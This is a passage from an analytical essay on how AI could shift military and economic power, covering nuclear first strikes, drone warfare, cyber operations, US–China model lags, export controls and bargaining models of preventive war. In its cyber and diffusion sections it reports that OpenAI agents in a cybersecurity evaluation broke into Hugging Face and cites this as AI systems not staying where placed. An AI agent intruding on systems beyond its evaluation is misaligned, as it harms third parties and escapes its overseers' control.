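The best objection to Fearon's argument is that the countermeasures he describes also take time. A state has to notice the threat, agree on a response, and build new hiding places or rewire its command systems, but an attacker who found a better way to analyse data from existing sensors could start using it within days.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate how large the mismatch could become. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress, at the earlier pace, by 2040. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which will carry American nuclear missiles, would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They add that researchers might make such discoveries inside a data centre, where rivals would see few signs of them.

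However, after a discovery about sensors, a country would probably still have to build them and spread them across the oceans before it could find submarines, and rivals could notice. Nuclear states could also respond quickly in some ways, such as by sending more submarines to sea or keeping bombers in the air. The danger is greatest if satellites and sensors already collect enough information to find hidden weapons and only the analysis is missing.

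The size of the rival's arsenal also matters. Fearon's description of thousands of steps fits an attack on Russia or the United States. Britain, by contrast, usually keeps only one of its four missile submarines at sea. Finding that submarine is still hard, but a state that could do it would have most of what it needed to disarm Britain.

Fearon also underestimates what a strike and a defence could achieve together. Suppose an attacker destroys, on average, 95 percent of a rival's 100 single-warhead launchers and intercepts 95 percent of the missiles that the rest fire. The strike alone would have less than a 1 percent chance of preventing all retaliation, but adding the defence would raise that to 78 percent. The two systems can therefore change the odds a great deal without being close to perfect, though no sane government should accept the remaining 22 percent risk of losing at least one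 city.

A partial advantage could also help in Fearon's nuclear auction, because a state that expects less damage can bid higher. This advantage may be small, since the United States has far more weapons than North Korea and still gets little from threatening it. Fear of a first strike could matter even if the strike would fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that unjustified worries about one could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

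Fearon's argument is convincing against the claim that a lead of a few months would let one country disarm a large nuclear power. It is weaker if the lead lasts for many years and the leader's industry grows explosively, because the leader could then build sensors and interceptors on a scale that no state has had to counter. The argument also doesn't rule out smaller gains. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

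### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, RAND, 2026) examines how AI would affect four contests in conventional war: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus defence.

On quantity and quality, they think AI favours numbers. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example, in which 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The researchers used the Lanchester square law, a century-old model of combat:

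Fighting strength = quality × number²

The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. RAND took the nine-to-one ratio from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and considers it about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

Large fleets used to be expensive, but robotic aircraft are cheaper because they need no pilots, life support or ejection seats. The researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the 300 fighters each cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about a third less in total than the fighters. However, the square law exaggerates the value of numbers because it assumes that every aircraft can always find a target.

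If RAND is right, turning an AI lead into military strength would depend even more on factories. The country with the best models might not be able to build the most drones, and Chinese companies already make most of the world's small civilian drones. But cheap drones take far less time to produce than an F-35, so the time from design to fielded force could shrink from decades to a year or two.

On hiding and finding, the RAND researchers expect AI to help both sides. AI could analyse satellite images and radio signals faster than people can. It could also run what they call "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy. They add that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method can always solve quickly. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate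 answers to such problems. A better reason to expect hiding to survive is that AI cannot analyse data that nobody has collected. (Fearon's chapter relies on earlier work by Edward Geist, who is also one of the RAND report's seven authors, so the two are not fully independent.)

The researchers expect less change in command. Headquarters and local units would each still know things the other does not, however capable their AI. Armies would therefore still do best when senior commanders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. RAND concludes that using AI well will be as much an organisational challenge as a technological one, and that the side that reorganises best might gain more than the side with the best algorithms.

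### Cyber operations

Turning an AI lead into military strength takes the fewest physical steps in cyber operations, because a cyberattack doesn't need a factory. CSET expects AI to affect the balance between offence and defence more directly in cyber than in other domains.

States have rarely achieved large strategic effects with cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict the results, complex secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. He thinks the shortage of experts mattered most and is the constraint AI will ease most. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that people have to plan and synchronise cyber operations well in advance, a delay that sufficiently capable AI could remove.

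AI's cyber abilities are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling within months, and that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. But these tests measure skill in controlled conditions, and a military network may have alert defenders and unfamiliar equipment. Success in a test therefore does not mean AI could disable such a network.

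AI also helps defenders. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face detected them almost instantly using its own AI agents. The article predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Heitzenrater and colleagues also think AI could help defenders in the long term by writing software with fewer flaws, although attackers could target the AI systems themselves. Armed forces often keep old software for decades, so the attackers' advantage could last for years.

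Computing power would limit how many operations a state could run at once. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect its country's computing to national use in an emergency. A country with many data centres might gain little from them in a crisis if redirecting them took months.

The effects of a cyberattack may also be temporary, because the victim can repair its systems and fix the flaws that the attack exploited. Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable Ukrainian society. An attacker would gain most by cutting a rival's communications while attacking with ships and missiles. Fearon accepts that this could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least in the short run, if one side alone could find all the flaws in its own systems while disabling the other's. If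 both sides had similar abilities, neither could trust its own equipment, which he thinks might make both slightly less willing to attack. A cyber lead could therefore shift military power within months, but mainly for a state that already had the forces to exploit it.

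## How quickly rivals copy a technological lead

A technological lead lasts as long as the *diffusion lag*, the time between a leader's first use of a technology and a rival's comparable use of it. Most recent estimates put Chinese AI models four to nine months behind American ones. But whole economies have taken decades to absorb technologies such as electricity, and a country's power depends more on that slower process.

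### How a lead leaks

Rivals can copy a technology most easily when its developers publish how it works. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Even after building the atomic bomb, the US government released the Smyth Report in August 1945, which explained in general terms how the bomb's fissile material was produced.

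Rivals can study a product once it has been sold or lost. Several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Soviet engineers took one apart, and their copy flew in 1947. The nearest equivalent in AI is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anyone with customer access can attempt it. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of extracting capabilities from American models this way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation.

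Spies can shorten the lag further, as Klaus Fuchs did for the Soviet bomb. AI developers have an unusually compact secret to protect, because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) fit on a few hard drives. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and could not learn from the weights alone how to train its successor.

Workers carry knowledge to rivals too. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824, but Samuel Slater left in 1789, having memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. He had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered one. AI researchers seem to carry less knowledge from America to China than stories about returning stars suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked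 at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. But a single researcher with the right knowledge may be enough for a rival to copy an advance.

A rival also benefits from just knowing that something is possible, because it can stop pursuing the alternatives. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. It published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer. Tom Davidson, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The advantage is smaller when the hard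 part is manufacturing. Few countries can build quiet submarines, for example, even though everyone has known for decades that they are possible.

### Copying a device and absorbing a technology

The table compares some historical lags. Ding and Dafoe are the source for the electricity dates.

| Technology | Leader | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
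| AI reasoning model | United States, 2024 | China, 2025 | 4 months |
| Tanks in battle | Britain, 1916 | Germany, 1918 | 18 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | China, 1964 | 19 years |
| Aircraft carrier in service | Britain, 1918 | Japan, 1922 | 4 years |
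| Aircraft carrier in service | Britain, 1918 | China, 2012 | 94 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Britain's 1910 electricity output per head | Britain, 1910 | Russia, 1930 | 20 years |

The shortest lags mostly involve rivals that were already working on the same thing. The United States had its own satellite programme before Sputnik flew, so its four-month lag reflects how close the race was and is weak evidence of how fast a rival can copy. The same is probably true of R1.

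In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether countries adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so a determined state can get them even if it is poor, as China did. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, because a navy has to buy the ships and aircraft, train pilots, rewrite its tactics, and promote officers who believe in air power over those who built careers on battleships. Most navies never built a carrier force, in some cases because they didn't need one.

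Some technologies are harder still to absorb because they have uses almost everywhere. Economists call these *general-purpose technologies*, and the standard examples are steam power, electricity and computers. They keep improving, and their full benefits come only when other things change to make use of them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

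Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply this to armed forces. Electricity changed military communications, searchlights, submarines and gun control, and it also raised the output of the factories that supplied them. It took many decades to spread through the services, and the countries that gained most had a strong civilian electrical industry to draw on. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity broadly. It was twenty years behind Britain in electricity output per head. (War, revolution and civil war took up part of those twenty years, so slow absorption can't explain all of the lag.)

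Jeffrey Ding extended the argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country rises more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely than by dominating the newest industry, and that this spread takes large numbers of ordinary engineers. The United States overtook Britain partly by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its manufacturing. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but it spread computers through its economy more slowly than the United States did and never caught up.

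Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might spread fast and narrow military gaps, because private companies develop it and sell it to anyone. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that a country that is behind can buy the technology and still lack the engineers, data and infrastructure to use it well. Older technologies show both effects. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a range of major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they first adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

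AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers that companies already own and could eventually do much of its own installation. So far adoption looks gradual, with only 22 percent of American firms using AI nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. These figures don't show which country is adopting AI faster, because one covers firms and the other covers people.

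### How far China trails in models and computing power

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight* (anyone can download and run them), while the best American ones are closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a second, rough measure of the American lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at four months, using a method that is generous to open models. For each day from January to May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of that model. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates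 that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so closing the gap at that pace would take about seven months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies may keep their best closed models to themselves.

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like an American model released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered the strongest open model of June.

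| Comparison | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, on average (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks (CAISI) | June 2026 | 4 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one general index in July to ninth by mid-September, as newer American models came out. A lag measured on the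 day a Chinese model comes out will understate China's usual lag, since the gap then widens until the next release.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed US models by only 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, so it doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese models were. Tom's Hardware projected in late November that the lag might grow to nine months. The best single guess for the lag in general ability is probably six to eight months.

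China is further behind in computing power than in AI models. By Segal's figures, US AI chip clusters had five times the capacity of China's in May 2025. If each country's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the chips that run models, China would reach the May 2025 US level about 21 months after that date. By this rough conversion, China's lag in computing power is around three times its lag in models.

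### What export controls have changed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting American chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 750 of the older H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, a leading developer uses tens of thousands of chips. The rule also requires licences to ship chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception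 for some American companies.

Four years of export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following the frontier. But this is weak evidence that the policy failed, because nobody can observe how far behind they would be without the controls. The effect on the quantity of computing power is easier to see. Qian judges that China is held back by a lack of advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for it. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Matching one Rubin would take 25 Huawei chips on that measure, but only about five on memory-reading speed.

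Tom's Hardware also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lost access to rented chips. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei chips, which slows it down now but would make future American controls less effective.

### From a time lag to a power gap

If two countries follow the same path and one is behind by a fixed time, the ratio between them is

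Leader's level / rival's level = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A four-month lag therefore means very different things at different speeds. The table gives the leader's advantage over its rival.

| Pace of growth | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% a year | 9% | 19% | 69% |
| Doubling every year | 26% | 59% | 300% |
| Doubling every four months | 100% | 300% | 6,300% |

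At the growth rates of the past two centuries, a four-month lead in everything would hardly matter. If military or industrial capacity doubled every four months, the same lead would make a country twice as strong as its rival.

While both countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. It widens only if growth speeds up or the lag lengthens, so the effect of faster research depends heavily on whether copying speeds up too. If AI made research ten times faster and a rival still took seven months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by almost six years of progress at today's pace. If the rival could use its own AI to copy ten times faster too, the lag would shrink to three weeks and the lead would be no larger than it is now.

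The truth is probably in between, since AI can speed up decoding a rival's method but not, at first, building data centres. Epoch AI's index provides a little evidence. It rose about 7 points a year between March 2023 and September 2024 and has risen 14 a year since. Open models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. So far the lag has not shrunk as progress accelerated, which favours the leader, but these periods overlap and the record is short.

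The percentages also apply only to the quantity that is growing, such as the length of task AI can complete. At METR's 89-day doubling time for that length, a country four months behind is behind by a factor of about 2.6. That does not make the leader 2.6 times as powerful, because its companies and armed forces still have to put the models to use. A country with slightly worse models and far more factories could gain more from AI than the country that invented it. Third countries can also download a Chinese open model and get most of the capability the leader had half a year earlier, without doing any research of their own.

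### Would copying stop one country from outgrowing the world?

Davidson argues that the largest economy could pull away from all others, and he finds the possibility of rivals copying its technology the most convincing objection. He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales that its own companies would be competing fiercely to make. He thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc of allies extending today's chip controls. A small group that seized power and controlled the economy through obedient AI could also stop the spread.

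One reply is that automated research would make secrets easier to keep. Thousands of people now work at the leading AI companies, and any of them can talk, change jobs or spy. If AI systems did the research, only a few dozen people might understand the newest methods, and nobody would write papers about them. Davidson himself wonders whether American companies could instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy their technology.

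This reply is persuasive about publication and workers who move. It is weaker about theft, because a thief who took the weights of an AI that does research would get the research staff along with the secrets. A company also can't assume its AI systems will stay where it puts them, as OpenAI agents demonstrated when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The reply doesn't cover trade, either. Customers can train on a model's answers or take apart a robot without an insider's help. And a rival only half a year behind would soon have automated researchers of its own.

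The lag formula can be used to test how much copying would matter. A country that starts with 25 percent of world output has to triple its output relative to everyone else's to reach half. One that starts with 15 percent, the American share at purchasing power parity, has to multiply its relative output by 5.7. The table shows how far behind the rest of the world would have to be for a country to reach half.

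| Output doubles every | Lag needed, starting from 25% | Lag needed, starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 38 months | 60 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |

The table concerns the rest of the world's lag in putting AI to work across the economy. With output doubling every year, that lag would have to be 19 months for the leader to reach half of world output. China's lag in models is shorter, at six to eight months, and a lag of that length would leave the leader well short of half. But electricity took much longer than 19 months to spread, and many countries might take longer than that to install robots even if they could download the software on the first day.

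The leader's own companies would keep that lag short by selling abroad. If American AI systems were running German factories within weeks of running American ones, Germany would hardly lag at all, however well the companies guarded their methods. The reply about leaks therefore does not refute Davidson's conclusion, since a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its companies from exporting their most profitable product. It might have to do this while Chinese companies offered the same customers a model half a year older.

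## Why a fast shift in power can make peaceful bargains fail

A country that expects a rival to pull far ahead in AI could accept a weaker position, or it could attack while it still has a good chance of winning. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. This motive recurs often, though the historian A. J. P. Taylor went too far in thinking that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Prussia, for example, was the rising power when it fought Austria in 1866.

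Fear of decline alone does not explain a war, because both states would usually do better by making a deal. According to political scientists, one reason such deals break down is that power is shifting too fast.

### Fearon's puzzle

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, and they could have avoided those losses by agreeing to the same result beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people who can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Each could instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, which is the $50 they can expect to win minus the $20 they pay. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

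If state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This *bargaining range* exists even if one state is much stronger, because the weaker one will accept less, so unequal power is not a reason for war.

The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy taking risks with their countries and that they can divide what they are arguing about. Fearon thinks they can usually divide it, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain.

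Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. Each may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and have reason to bluff. Or they may see a deal that both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from wars whose harm falls on others, although he thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice. According to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025), widely used textbooks have now replaced the older idea of war as a pursuit of victory with the view of war as failed bargaining.

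### The commitment problem

A shift in power creates the second kind of difficulty, a *commitment problem*. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will want to renegotiate. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are better.

A declining state can have reason to fight even if neither side misjudges the other and it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. An Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have driven hard bargains with every country that needed the oil, even though nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States.

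In 2004 Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, proved that bargaining fails when power shifts too quickly, by more in one period than the *bargaining surplus*, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. The rising state would like to offer its rival enough to prevent a war, but it can hand over only so much before it grows stronger and its promises lose their value. The result covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) used it to tie together several explanations of war.

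Powell thinks bluffing and secrecy are poor explanations for some wars. In the 1930s, British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly to find out. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, because they concluded that he wanted more than they would ever give. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have led to a settlement.

The same logic applies when striking first gives a large advantage. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Conceding a mountain pass or fortified border can have a similar effect, since the state that receives it is then in a stronger position to demand more.

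### How fast is too fast

A simple version of Powell's model gives a test. Two states divide a stake worth 1 a year. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p, and the winner takes the whole stake from then on. Both states value next year's stake at d times this year's, so the whole stake from this year on is worth 1 / (1 − d) today. A war costs the declining state cD and the rising state cR, both in units of one year's stake.

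If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p(now)) / (1 − d) − cD

If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the entire stake this year and, from next year on, everything except what the rising state could get by fighting then. The best possible offer is therefore worth

1 / (1 − d) − d × [p(next year) / (1 − d) − cR]

The declining state does better by fighting if the first amount is larger, which happens when

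d × p(next year) − p(now) > (1 − d)(cD + d × cR)

The left side is the discounted increase in the rising state's chance of winning. The right side is the savings from avoiding war, converted into a yearly amount.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real countries. Let d be 0.95 and let a war cost each side 2, a tenth of the whole stream's value. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7 in one year, the left side is 0.265 and the right side is 0.195. Bargaining fails, even though both states have complete information and war is costly to both. If the same rise takes 30 equal yearly steps, the left side in the first year is slightly below zero, so the declining state has no reason to attack.

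If a war costs each state 20, the right side of the inequality is 1.95. The left side can never exceed 0.95, so no shift is fast enough to cause war. A cost of 20 equals the value of holding the whole stake for ever, so a state would not fight even if it were certain to win. Two nuclear powers are roughly in this situation if their ability to retaliate survives advances in AI. But the model measures costs relative to the stake. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence would value the stake much more, so the same destruction would count for less.

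Fearon's original version gives a much lower bar. He assumes that the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves, so his condition is

d × p(next year) − p(now) > (1 − d)² × cD

With the same numbers, the right side is only 0.005. A one-year rise from 0.4 to 0.43 would then be enough to cause war, while in Powell's version the chance has to reach 0.63. Powell's test identifies shifts so fast that no credible offer could prevent war, but a rising state that bargains greedily could cause a war with a much smaller shift.

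Beyond a certain point, extra speed also matters little in this model. If the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 took one month instead of a year, the left side would grow only from 0.265 to 0.297. The effect could be larger in practice, because governments need time to negotiate, while in the model they can make offers instantly.

### Slow shifts and patient states

Powell's test covers only the next year, but a declining state can consider later years too. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift may cause war only after a delay.

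To see why, suppose that the rising state hands over the entire stake for n years and then bargains from its new strength. Even that offer is too small if

d^n × p(year n) − p(now) > (1 − d)(cD + d^n × cR)

With d = 0.95 and costs of 2, the 30-year rise is still peaceful. If the states are more patient, with d = 0.99, the left side over 30 years is 0.118 and the right side is 0.035, so bargaining fails. Each yearly step is too small for the one-year test to show any danger.

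Part of this result arises because the loss from war shrinks relative to the stakes. When d rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the stream of future stakes becomes worth 100 instead of 20, so a loss of 2 falls from a tenth of its value to a fiftieth. Powell notes the same problem with assuming a fixed loss and suggests that it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the stake. For each assumption, the table shows the longest that a steady rise from 0.4 to 0.7 could take and still make bargaining fail.

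| Discount factor | War cost to each side | Cost as a share of the stake's total value | Longest rise that causes war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 5% | 7 years |
| 0.95 | 2 | 10% | 3 years |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100% | none |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2% | 48 years |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10% | 18 years |

Greater patience alone therefore extends the dangerous period from 3 years to 18. For extremely patient states, the speed of the shift doesn't matter, and bargaining fails if the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than f / (1 − f) in total, where f is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the increase has to exceed 0.25. If war destroys half, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

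The right discount factor for a real government is hard to determine. Leaders who face an election or a coup may care little about the balance of power in 30 years. But states outlive their leaders, and generals and diplomats often plan decades ahead.

Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power. For that chance to rise from 0.4 to 0.7, its power must grow 3.5-fold relative to its rival's. This takes 25 years at a growth gap of 5 percentage points, about the fastest that Japan or China sustained for two decades. It takes about four years at the 30-point gap in Binder's automated economy with all its obstacles, and less than two at 67 points. With d at 0.95 and costs of 2, peaceful bargaining would still work in the 25-year shift, the four-year shift would be near the borderline, and the shift of less than two years would cause war. In real wars,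 geography and allies also affect who wins.

The delay in Krainin's result matters for AI because people may see a jump coming long before it happens. Suppose both states know that the rising state's chance of winning will stay at 0.4 for ten years and then jump to 0.7. With d at 0.95 and costs of 2, the declining state would attack after seven years, three years before the jump and before any measurable change in the balance of power.

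### Bargaining over the shift itself

Unlike the rising state in these models, real states can often stop themselves from rising. They have created demilitarised zones to make surprise attacks harder and have abandoned weapons programmes. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war if both sides have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power.

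The worked example shows why the rising state might agree to a smaller or slower rise. If it lets its chance of winning rise to 0.70 in one year, its rival attacks now, and that war is worth 6 to the rising state. If it stops at 0.62, its rival accepts peace, and the rising state gets at least 9.9, even if it gives away the whole of the first year's stake. It could also reach 0.70 peacefully by spreading the rise evenly over four years.

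Fearon had already suggested that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example of this. Under that practice, a state that won territory let its rivals have some too.

Given Chadefaux's result, the question becomes why states so rarely negotiate limits on their own power. One reason is that most great powers have several rivals, and a limit that reassures one may leave the state exposed to another. Domestic politics is another reason, since few governments survive agreeing to hold back their own economies. The other side must also be able to check compliance. Counting battleships in a harbour was fairly easy, but seeing what a company is training in its data centres would be much harder.

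A limit on AI would require unusually large sacrifices because the same systems that make a country stronger also make it richer. A country that capped its AI research would lose medicines and productivity gains as well as weapons, whereas Britain could build fewer battleships without giving up any consumer goods.

A leader that refused such limits could still try to convince others that it would not abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find that this would be difficult if everyone were certain that only the United States would get such AI.

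One problem is that promises depend on penalties for breaking them, and those penalties may look small later. A government can stake its reputation on a public pledge, but it might not care much about its reputation if it were about to dominate the world. Similarly, a financial penalty that seems enormous today could be trivial after years of explosive growth. Patell and Guest also warn that intentions change. A rival might believe the current president but still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anyone who held it.

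They think the most reliable measures would make abuse difficult or impossible, such as designing chips that cannot run AI with certain capabilities. Many of these measures need technology that does not exist yet. But partial reassurance might be enough to keep rivals from attacking, because they are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. The reassurance might also need to last only until rivals caught up, which would take months if the gap between AI models stayed as it is today.

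### Uncertain shifts

Uncertainty can also make war more likely. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro outlines a theory that he and Alexandre Debs published in 2014. They argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, such as a nuclear weapons programme, and rarely from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, they can threaten to attack before it makes the state stronger, so the state decides not to invest and peace holds.

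Peaceful bargains can fail when a state is able to develop weapons in secret. The state may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon, and the rivals may attack on suspicion because they cannot tell whether it is developing one. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was aimed at a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

Suppose that in the worked example neither state knows whether the jump from 0.4 to 0.7 will happen next year. With d at 0.95 and war costs of 2, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the chance of the jump is above 75 percent. If war would cost each side 1, a 41 percent chance is enough. A state that expects war to cost it little can therefore attack on weak evidence, and sometimes the jump it feared would not have happened.

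AI fits the theory only partly. Large data centres are easy to see from space, but Pruet and colleagues point out that discoveries inside them may leave few signs. Debs and Monteiro consider this combination dangerous, because rivals would know that a country could be making a breakthrough but not whether it had made one. However, the peaceful outcome they describe depends on a state being willing to give up the investment. Companies are building AI mainly to make money, and a government would find it much harder to give up an industry than a weapons programme. AI-driven growth might therefore more closely resemble the economic growth that Debs and Monteiro regard as a rare cause of preventive war.

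### Statistical tests

Researchers have found this theory hard to test because it concerns what leaders expect. Databases record how power actually changed, which is a poor guide to what leaders expected. A successful preventive war also stops the rise that leaders feared, so that rise never appears in the data.

In an early test, published in 2003, Douglas Lemke found little support for the preventive motive. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), addressed the measurement problem by building a statistical model of power and using its forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that war was more likely when the forecast shift was larger. This is better evidence than a comparison with observed shifts, though it assumes that leaders' expectations resembled the model's forecasts.

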